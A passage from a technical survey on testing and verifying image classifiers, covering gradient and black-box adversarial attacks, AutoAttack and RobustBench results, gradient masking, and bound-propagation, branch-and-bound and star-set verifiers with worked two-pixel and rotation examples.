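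MLCheck's surrogate is another substitute for the gradient. If a surrogate of the linear score gets a share $q$ of the signs right, following it lowers the margin by $(2q-1)\,\varepsilon w d$. With 60% of the signs right, that is a fifth of the worst-case reduction, or 19 standard deviations for 3,072 inputs, so even a poor surrogate would do far better than random testing.

Learning the signs is the hard part, because estimating 3,072 unknown weights takes roughly as many informative predictions. The surrogate therefore saves few queries compared with finite differences. In a deep network, the effective weights also differ from picture to picture because different ReLUs are active. The surrogate therefore has to match the model in all $d$ directions near the decision boundary around the picture under test, and random queries rarely land there.

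Surrogates work better when their builder has realistic pictures to train them on. Goodfellow and colleagues found that pictures crafted against one digit classifier caused a 40.9% error rate in another, compared with 89.4% for pictures crafted with the second classifier's own gradients. But Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Square Attack* that query counts leave out the effort of training the surrogate, which is particularly great for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

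### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The attack in the noise experiment was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the network as linear around the picture $x$. It uses the training loss $J$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

For a linear model, this is exactly the worst change. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That radius is less extreme than it looks, because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white and people can still read the altered digits. On an ordinary photograph, a change the size of the smallest brightness step altered the label given by GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time.

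Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow the bends that FGSM ignores:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ moves any pixel that has left its allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) became standard, as did the defence built on it, adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by PGD. The case for PGD, as summarised in *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), is that runs from many random starting points end at similar maxima, which suggests that no other attack using only first derivatives would do much better.

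That was too optimistic about PGD as people actually ran it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. The loss fails when the network is very confident. If $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class, $p_i$ the probability of a rival and $z$ the scores, the gradient is

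$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every term approaches zero. In single precision, the whole gradient rounds to zero once the correct class's score exceeds every other score by about 100, and PGD stops moving. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predicted label, so a network can look robust only because its scores are large. Croce and Hein found that one published defence had a zero gradient for almost every pixel, and that dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work.

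Their remedy has two parts. Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best picture so far. The second part is a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

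The numerator of the new loss is the margin over the closest rival, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Across 43 defended models, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy (the share of test pictures labelled correctly even after the attack) of 54.8%. Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the new one, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

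AutoAttack combines four attacks so that a weakness in one need not spoil the result:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at a chosen wrong class, for 100 steps against each of nine classes
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also against nine classes
- Square Attack, a black-box attack, with 5,000 model runs.

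When neither of the two Auto-PGD attacks succeeds on an image, they together compute 1,000 gradients, each with one forward and one backward pass. Estimating the same number of gradients by finite differences would take about three million forward passes for a 32 by 32 colour image.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Most of the original evaluations had used PGD or something weaker, so a tester with full access to the weights can still miss many failures. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

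### RobustBench and its standing in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on defended image classifiers. It also accepts results from attacks that researchers have adapted to a particular defence, and ranks each model by its lowest known robust accuracy. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. An undefended network in this ranking labels 94.78% of the original pictures correctly and 0.0% after the attack.

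The top model on CIFAR-10 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). After adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic images, its accuracy is 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the Bartoldson model first on CIFAR-10. That study attacked only a quarter of the test images to save computation, so even white-box search is computationally demanding for some researchers.

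Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 defended models across four of RobustBench's rankings and found none newer than 2024. The best ImageNet model kept 62.12% accuracy under attacks with half the radius used for CIFAR. Bunzel mainly examined how these defences affect accuracy on unaltered images, where the CIFAR-10 models averaged 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design. AutoAttack remains in general use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the standard tool.

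### Square Attack: no weights, but an assumption about images

Square Attack uses only the model's scores, not its weights, but it relies on how image classifiers work. It therefore helps to separate the value of the weights from the value of knowing that the input is an image. It starts by adding vertical stripes, one pixel wide, in which each colour value goes up or down by $\varepsilon$. At each step it picks a square at a random position, sets the change in each colour inside the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, runs the model, and keeps the new picture if the margin has fallen. The squares cover 5% of the picture at first and shrink on a fixed schedule.

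The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies the same small filter to every patch of the picture. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square (or the shape closest to one) fully covers the most filter positions. In the linear example, squares help when neighbouring pixels push the score the same way, because the search then has fewer separate signs to find.

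They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three undefended networks, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and at most 10,000 model runs per picture. It succeeded on 99.7% of the correctly classified pictures for Inception v3 and 100.0% for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Successful attacks took an average of 197 runs on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was 1, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

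They also removed the image-specific parts one at a time, on ResNet-50:

| Pixels changed at each step | Direction of change | Starting point | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | separate for every value | random | 393 |
| scattered | one per colour | stripes | 339 |
| square | separate for every value | stripes | 153 |
| square | one per colour | random | 91 |
| square | one per colour | stripes | 73 |

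Assumptions about images therefore cut the number of runs the search needed by a factor of about five, but didn't affect whether it succeeded, since every version had a failure rate of 0.0%. Even the version with scattered pixels and a random start needed only 393 runs, while a single finite-difference gradient would have taken about 150,000. The main reduction came from keeping the changes that lowered the margin, which is possible for any model that returns scores.

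This makes the earlier TensorFuzz result seem weaker evidence against black-box search. Both tools make random changes, but Square Attack uses them to lower a number. A general framework could probably recover much of its loss by letting users state a property as a margin to lower instead of a pass-or-fail assertion. However, these were easy targets, because the radius allows nearly 13 brightness steps per value and an undefended network fails under far less than the worst-case change.

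Defended networks take much more work to attack. On an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to a million runs per picture, split into 50 restarts of 20,000. Square Attack reduced the robust accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result. On a second classifier it reached 92.58%, lower than the white-box record of 93.33%. Access to the weights can thus save much computation without revealing more failures, at least on digits with 784 inputs. Larger images should be harder, because the progress per step guaranteed by the convergence proof for a variant of the attack shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs. That proof covers only smooth networks and ignores the limits on pixel values.

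### When a search finds nothing

Researchers have often concluded that a network was robust when their search was just poor, because some defences hide the gradient without removing the failures. The two-pixel network from the first section shows how this problem, called gradient masking, can happen. At the original picture, class B's ReLU is off, so B's score is zero and stays zero under small changes. A gradient attack designed only to raise B's score would never move, because the gradient is zero, even though a counterexample exists at a radius of 0.25.

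*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes two common forms of masking. Some defences insert a step that has no usable derivative, such as rounding, and others add randomness that makes the gradient misleading. Other researchers re-tested a group of such defences with white-box attacks and broke all of them except adversarial training. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) explains that attackers get past a step without a derivative by running the real step on the forward pass and substituting a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

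Masking can also arise by accident, and a single PGD run can then greatly overstate robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues took MNIST classifiers trained to resist small changes to every pixel and attacked them with changes limited by Euclidean norm. At a limit of 2.5, robust accuracy was 69.2% after one run of PGD, 36.0% after PGD with 100 restarts, and 2.4% after a single run of Square Attack.

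AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly for this reason, but its results are not final either. RobustBench lists several models whose scores fell after somebody tried a more suitable attack:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | What lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | a smooth approximation of the added step |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | a smooth approximation of the added step |
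| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | pictures crafted against the model it was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | a run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse would rank first on CIFAR-10 by AutoAttack score, and Bunzel, who used those scores, calls it the most robust model, but RobustBench ranks it second. In the neural ODE result, an attack using a surrogate also succeeded where direct attacks had failed, though it had the advantage of a surrogate closely related to the target network.

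To limit the problem, RobustBench excludes some designs, including classifiers with zero gradients, and marks results that AutoAttack flags as possibly unreliable. Automatic warnings are improving. *Auto-ART* (2026) detected masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be from about 64% to nearly 100%. A warning is a reason to search harder, but a search can still be inadequate without one.

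Every robust accuracy on the leaderboard is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack can only lower. One entry, a small five-layer network trained to be easy to verify, also has a lower limit. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and 32.24% has been proved, which leaves about 40 of the 10,000 test pictures undecided. Training for verification greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, and this network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. For the top-ranked network, the leaderboard gives an upper limit of 73.71% and no proved figure.

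## Proofs that no small change to the pixels alters the label

Attacks give only upper bounds on robustness, so a user who wants assurance also needs a lower bound. Specialised verifiers provide this by proving that the margin stays above some value for all allowed pixel changes. Most of these tools use the network's weights but treat the image as a plain list of numbers.

### A proof for two pixels

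Consider a picture with two pixel values, $x = (0.6, 0.4)$, each free to move by up to 0.1. The first pixel then lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. A small network computes two hidden values and a margin:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 + 0.05$$

At the original picture the margin is 0.25. The task is to prove that it stays positive throughout the region.

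The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0 and 0.4, so the ReLU in $h_1$ never switches off, and verification researchers call it stable. The expression $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the ReLU in $h_2$ can be on or off, which makes it unstable. Since $h_1$ is at least 0 and $h_2$ is at most 0.2, the margin is at least $0 - 0.2 + 0.05 = -0.15$. This bound is correct, but because it is negative, it doesn't show whether the label can change. The bound is loose because it combines values from two different pictures: $h_1$ reaches 0 only at (0.5, 0.5), and $h_2$ reaches 0.2 only at (0.7, 0.5).

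A linear relaxation avoids some of this mismatch by keeping $h_2$ as a function of the pixels. The graph of a ReLU is bent, and a straight line joining its two end points lies on or above it. Here the line gives $h_2 \le 0.5\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.1$. Substituting this into the margin gives

$$m \;\ge\; 0.5\,x_1 - 1.5\,x_2 + 0.45$$

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals −0.05. That is an improvement, but still not a proof.

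The last step treats the two states of the unstable ReLU separately. If it is on, $h_2$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and the margin is $1.05 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.05. If it is off, $h_2$ is 0 and the margin is $x_1 - x_2 + 0.05$, which is also at least 0.05. Every allowed picture falls under one of these cases, so the label does not change. In this example 0.05 is also the exact minimum, since the margin takes that value at (0.5, 0.5).

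### Bounds for a deep network

Interval propagation repeats the first calculation layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs of $Wx + b$ have midpoints $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. This takes little more computation than running the network twice. However, the mismatch between $h_1$ and $h_2$ recurs in every layer, and in an ordinary deep network the final intervals are usually far too wide to prove anything.

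Zonotopes keep a record of which pixel each uncertainty came from. In the example, write the pixels as $0.6 + 0.1e_1$ and $0.4 + 0.1e_2$, where each $e$ can take any value from −1 to 1. Additions and subtractions act on these expressions exactly. For the unstable ReLU, a zonotope method encloses the bent graph between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol $e_3$ for the gap between them. The margin becomes

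$$m = 0.2 + 0.05\,e_1 - 0.15\,e_2 - 0.05\,e_3$$

Its lowest value is −0.05, the same as for the linear relaxation. CORA and PyRAT, two verifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, use zonotopes.

The most successful family of methods works backwards from the margin. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced one of them, CROWN. For an unstable ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, CROWN uses one line below the graph and one above:

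$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

CROWN starts by writing the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It replaces each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line, and each one that has a positive weight with its lower line. It then replaces each $z$ with its formula in terms of the previous layer, and repeats these steps until only pixel values remain. The result is a single linear function of the picture that never exceeds the margin. CROWN needs $l$ and $u$ for every ReLU beforehand, and finds them by applying the same procedure to each hidden unit in turn.

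DeepPoly computes much the same bounds as CROWN using abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis, and later papers often report the two as one method. CROWN also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, which it bounds with tangents and chords.

For $m$ layers of $n$ units, CROWN's computation grows in proportion to $m^2 n^3$, and Zhang and colleagues computed bounds for networks of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. But the bounds were weak on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, where the average radius that CROWN could certify was 0.00169, less than half of one brightness step. An ordinary image file can't record a change smaller than a whole step, so most certificates of that size cover no image other than the original.

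### Why a box suits this calculation

When each pixel may move independently by up to $\varepsilon$, the allowed region is a box. The lowest value of a linear function $a \cdot x + c$ over a box has a simple formula:

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} (a \cdot x + c) \;=\; a \cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

Each pixel moves to whichever end of its range lowers the total. The FGSM attack does the same calculation on an approximation of the network, while the verifier does it on a function guaranteed to lie below the margin. If the allowed change is instead limited in Euclidean length, a similar formula holds with a different norm of $a$.

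The calculation shows why these tools can handle images that a general framework cannot. Random testing has almost no chance of finding the worst of the $2^{3072}$ corners, but the formula finds it by adding up 3,072 absolute values. More pixels make the sum larger and the bound lower, so large images are still harder to certify at a given radius. However, the search time depends mainly on how many ReLUs are unstable, rather than on the number of pixels.

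A box describes some realistic changes poorly. For example, the pictures produced by rotating a photograph lie along a curve in pixel space, and a box big enough to contain that curve also contains many pictures that no rotation could produce.

### Better slopes

CROWN sets the lower slope $\alpha$ to 1 if $u \ge -l$ and to 0 otherwise. But every value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a tool can search for the one that gives the tightest bound. The choice does not affect the worked example, where the unstable ReLU has a negative weight and only the upper line matters. For the quantity $2h_2 - (x_1 + x_2)$ over the same region, however, slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −1.2, while a slope of 0.5 gives −1, the exact minimum.

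*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tunes all the slopes together by following gradients, as in training a network. This method became known as α-CROWN. The search can stop at any time and the bound stays sound, because a poor slope only weakens the bound. If the limits $l$ and $u$ are fixed, the best possible slopes give the same answer as a linear-programming solver working on the relaxed network. Tuning the slopes for earlier layers too tightens $l$ and $u$, and the final bound can then be tighter than the solver's.

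### Branch and bound

When the bound is still negative, a verifier can split an unstable ReLU into its two states, as in the worked example, and bound each case separately. A case with a positive bound is proved. In the others, the verifier splits another ReLU, and it stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With $k$ unstable ReLUs there may be as many as $2^k$ cases, but if the bounds are tight, most are proved after a few splits.

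A verifier could split the pixel ranges instead. Splitting input ranges works for ACAS Xu, where halving each of the five ranges produces 32 smaller boxes. Halving every range of a 32 by 32 colour picture would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes. Xu and colleagues therefore split ReLUs, and note that splitting inputs does not scale to CIFAR-10.

Splitting also provides information that plain CROWN leaves unused. Suppose the verifier is working on the case where the unstable ReLU in the example is on, so that $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, and it needs a lower bound on $x_1 + 2x_2$. Over the whole box the minimum is 1.1, at (0.5, 0.3), but that picture does not belong to this case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the condition to the bound with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$:

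$$x_1 + 2x_2 \;\ge\; x_1 + 2x_2 - \beta\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The inequality holds because the bracket is never negative in this case. With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side becomes $x_2 + 1$, which is at least 1.3 over the box, and 1.3 is the true minimum. β-CROWN tunes one such multiplier per split, along with the slopes, and any permitted values give a valid bound.

The multipliers are also needed for completeness. After many splits, some cases have contradictory conditions that no image can satisfy. Plain CROWN cannot detect this, so a search that uses it alone may never rule out those cases. Xu and colleagues used a linear-programming solver to check for contradictions. In β-CROWN, contradictory conditions let the bound grow without limit as the multipliers increase, so the tool can detect them without a separate solver.

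### What graphics processors contribute

Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplications by the network's weight matrices, which graphics processors (GPUs) already do quickly when they run the network. A GPU can also bound many cases at once. A linear-programming solver takes a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before, so its work is hard to spread over thousands of small processors.

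Wang and colleagues compared complete verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each:

| Method | Average time (seconds) | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver (MIPplanet) | 2,850 | not given | 68% |
| Linear-programming bounds (BaBSR) | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN bounds (Fast and Complete) | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
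| β-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, newer splitting rule | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN with BaBSR's splitting rule worked through roughly 5,000 times as many cases per second as BaBSR itself. Each linear-programming bound took so long that BaBSR had examined only about a thousand cases on average. The newer splitting rule, which tests a few promising ReLUs before choosing one, then halved the time again. The comparison does not separate better algorithms from better hardware, and Wang and colleagues took many of the other tools' times from earlier publications. But the differences are much too large for a faster processor of the same kind to explain.

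### Exact solvers and cutting planes

Earlier complete tools either passed the problem to a general solver or adapted one. Reluplex, from 2017, adds special handling of ReLUs to an SMT solver, the kind of logical solver that MLCheck uses. According to the CROWN paper, Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest change that alters the label of one input to a network with 5 inputs and 300 units. Its successor, Marabou, uses the simplex algorithm for the linear constraints and postpones decisions about ReLUs for as long as possible. It also avoids some of those decisions by deducing which ReLUs must be on or off.

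MIPVerify uses mixed-integer programming, in which some variables can only be whole numbers. For the unstable ReLU in the worked example, with $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, the encoding is

$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge z, \quad h_2 \le 0.2\,p, \quad h_2 \le z + 0.2\,(1 - p), \quad p \in \{0, 1\}$$

The encoding is exact because $p = 1$ forces $h_2 = z$ and $p = 0$ forces $h_2 = 0$. If $p$ may also take fractional values, the problem becomes an ordinary linear programme that is much easier to solve, but the margin it gives is again −0.05.

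Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* that bound propagation is two to three orders of magnitude faster than an off-the-shelf solver, especially on large networks. This is perhaps the most direct measure of how much slower a general solver is, because both approaches check the same property of the same network. Part of the speed advantage comes from the GPU.

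General solvers still had one advantage in cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude impossible fractional solutions but no valid ones. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a mixed-integer solver using them could sometimes, even without splitting, quickly solve problems on which the leading verifiers ran out of time. In the worked example, $h_2$ never exceeds $h_1$ because $x_2$ never exceeds 0.5. Adding the constraint $h_2 \le h_1$ raises the bound from −0.05 to 0.05 without any splitting.

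GCP-CROWN lets bound propagation use constraints that can connect units in any layers. A mixed-integer solver, with its own splitting switched off, generates these constraints on CPUs while the GPU works through the cases. The combination was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, taking under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

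Later work derives such constraints from the verifier's own search. Once a tool has proved that the label cannot change when one ReLU is on and another is off, a single constraint can exclude that combination from every other branch. *BICCOS*, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), builds on this idea and handles networks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods. α,β-CROWN now combines all of these techniques. In 2025 it also gained a procedure that discards the parts of a case already known to be safe. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) say in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this can more than halve the running time on one kind of control problem.

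### Star sets and ImageStar

Another approach follows the whole set of allowed pictures through the network as a star set, which consists of a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one may go in each direction. In the worked example, the directions are the two pixels, with weights $e_1$ and $e_2$. When the set reaches the unstable ReLU, an exact method cuts it along the line $e_1 + e_2 = 0$ and continues with two smaller stars. The network is linear on each star, so the method gives the exact set of possible outputs. NNV, a tool of this type, can therefore construct the complete set of counterexamples, while other verifiers return only one.

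ImageStar is the version of the star for convolutional networks. Its centre and directions are pictures, and since convolution is linear, the tool can apply the filter to each of them separately. Few other techniques in the field take account of the picture's shape. ImageStar is practical when only a few pixels may change. If every value in a 32 by 32 colour picture may change, the star starts with 3,072 direction pictures, and the tool has to pass each one through every layer.

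In a large independent comparison, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the literature, with 100 images per network and a radius of 0.012, about three brightness steps. The star-set tool nnenum settled 1,754 of 2,500 MNIST problems on ReLU networks, but only 76 of 2,500 on CIFAR-10. Its 3 GB memory limit may have contributed to the CIFAR-10 result.

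### What the tools assume

König used every tool with its default settings, as a newcomer would, so the study shows fairly well what these methods require. One requirement is access to the weights. A company that buys a classifier as an online service can run Square Attack on it but none of the verifiers described here.

The tool must also support every layer in the network. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of a picture, is common in image classifiers, but of the five CPU tools, only Marabou could process it. Marabou settled 5 of 400 problems with max pooling on MNIST and none of 100 on CIFAR-10. Neurify failed on many MNIST networks because they stored a picture as a three-dimensional array and the tool expected two or four dimensions.

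Support has improved a good deal since then. Ladner and colleagues list convolutions, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks and transformers as supported by α,β-CROWN. But the vision transformers in their 2026 benchmark have only two or three layers and under 80,000 weights, and the transformers' designers replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. These transformers label about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

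Even on a supported network, the tool needs most ReLUs to be stable. The area between a ReLU and its upper line is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,|l|\,u$, so doubling the input range makes the error about four times as large. A larger radius widens the ranges and makes more ReLUs unstable, so the difficulty can rise very steeply with $\varepsilon$. Unstable ReLUs also make proofs harder even when the classifier's behaviour stays the same. The benchmark generator ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs without changing the function it computes, and the property becomes harder to prove.

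Counts of "solved" problems need some care because they include both proofs and counterexamples. König's three GPU tools together settled 2,364 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems on ReLU networks, but 2,262 of those answers were counterexamples and only 102 were proofs. On MNIST, they produced 2,180 proofs and 128 counterexamples. Few proofs were possible on CIFAR-10 because most of the networks were not robust at that radius.

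### Why some problems stay out of reach

Xu and colleagues credit the proof that ReLU verification is NP-complete to the 2017 paper on Reluplex. The problem is hard because a network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\max(0,\, c - a - b)$ equals 1 exactly when this condition fails. The expression $\max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x - 1)$ is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Adding up these expressions for every condition and variable gives a network with one hidden layer whose output can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast complete verifier would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark along these lines, with up to 100 variables and known answers.

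NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained classifiers are not logic puzzles. The convex relaxation barrier is more of a daily obstacle. Any method that relaxes each ReLU separately can do no better than the three lines that enclose the ReLU's graph most tightly, a triangle formed by 0, $z$ and the upper line. In the worked example that limit is −0.05, however long the tool runs. Getting past it requires splitting, or constraints that involve several units at once. Wang and colleagues compared the options on 1,000 pictures per network:

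| Network | Separate relaxation (CROWN/DeepPoly) | Several units at once (PRIMA) | Splitting (β-CROWN) | Upper limit from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 units | 16.0% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9% | 44.6% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
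| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

On the small convolutional MNIST network, splitting left about 5 pictures in 1,000 undecided. On the fully connected network it left 143, even though that network has just 500 hidden units, so size alone does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. For the residual network, the simple relaxation was nearly enough without splitting.

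Semidefinite programming, which needs more computation, can also give tighter bounds than separate relaxation. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, it verified 43.4% of pictures, compared with 1.0% for CROWN, but took more than 20 hours per picture. β-CROWN verified 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds per picture. For now, checking many cases with a fast but looser bound seems to be a better use of computing time than calculating one very tight bound.

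### Training networks to be provable

The weights determine how loose the bounds are, so certified training includes the bounds in the training loss to find weights that keep them tight. Adversarial training lowers the loss on a picture that an attack has altered, whereas certified training lowers a loss computed from the worst scores that interval propagation allows over the whole region. Intervals are the loosest bounds described here, but they are fast enough to compute at every training step, and training finds weights for which they are reasonably accurate.

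The price is accuracy. A network that has to keep its intervals narrow has less freedom to respond to fine detail, and some of that detail helps to tell a cat from a dog. MTL-IBP, a recent method, softens the demand by mixing two losses:

$$L = (1 - \kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

A small $\kappa$ gives a more accurate network that is harder to verify, and leaves more of the work to branch and bound.

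Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks trained in this way. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of the 10,000 test pictures. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest figure a perfect verifier could reach.

| Data set and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
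|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

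At a radius of 2/255, the standard network labels 83.54% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about 11 percentage points below the undefended network on RobustBench. That could be acceptable where a proof is valuable. At 8/255, accuracy falls to 57.19%, more than 36 points below the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench, for which no robust accuracy has been proved. A classifier that mislabels more than two in five ordinary pictures has little practical use, even if a verifier can prove that small changes to the other pictures won't alter their labels.

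Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 2/255 the wide network's certified accuracy is nearly six points lower than the standard network's, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many pictures for the wide network. If most of those pictures are safe, the wide network is more robust. Across all six networks the verifier timed out 2,994 times, at 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without an answer.

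## Proofs about rotation, lighting, camera movement and covered patches

The verifiers in the previous section let every pixel value change independently, but real disturbances usually change pixels together. When a camera tilts or a cloud passes, one or two numbers, such as an angle or a change in brightness, determine how thousands of pixel values change. A tool that treats the angle as its input has an input dimension of 1 instead of 3,072. However, it needs an exact rule for turning the angle into a picture, and its proofs apply only to pictures that follow that rule.

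### A tilted line

Take a 5 by 5 picture that is black (0) except for a white line (1) along the middle row, and rotate it about its centre by an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 30 degrees. Each pixel of the rotated picture gets its value from a point in the original, and that point usually falls between pixels. The most common rule for this, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Call the pixel just to the right of the centre $A$ and the pixel directly above it $B$. The rule then gives

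$$A = 1 - \sin\theta, \qquad B = 1 - \cos\theta + \sin\theta$$

As the line tilts, it moves out of $A$ and into $B$, so $A$ falls from 1 to 0.5 while $B$ rises from 0 to 0.63. Suppose a classifier's margin is $A + B - 0.8$. For real rotations, $A + B$ equals $2 - \cos\theta$, which is never below 1, so the margin is at least 0.2.

A verifier that uses only the range of each pixel must combine the lowest $A$ with the lowest $B$, which gives a lower bound of $0.5 + 0 - 0.8 = -0.3$. This bound corresponds to a picture in which the line has faded from $A$ without appearing in $B$. No rotation produces such a picture, but the separate pixel intervals allow it.

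Splitting the angle range helps because $A$ and $B$ can disagree less over a short range. Two pieces of 15 degrees still leave a lower bound of −0.06. With three pieces of 10 degrees, the bounds are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, which completes the proof. Splitting is practical here because there is only one range to split.

The alternative is to keep each pixel tied to the angle. If $t$ runs from 0 to 1 as the angle goes from 0 to 30 degrees, two straight lines that stay below the curves are

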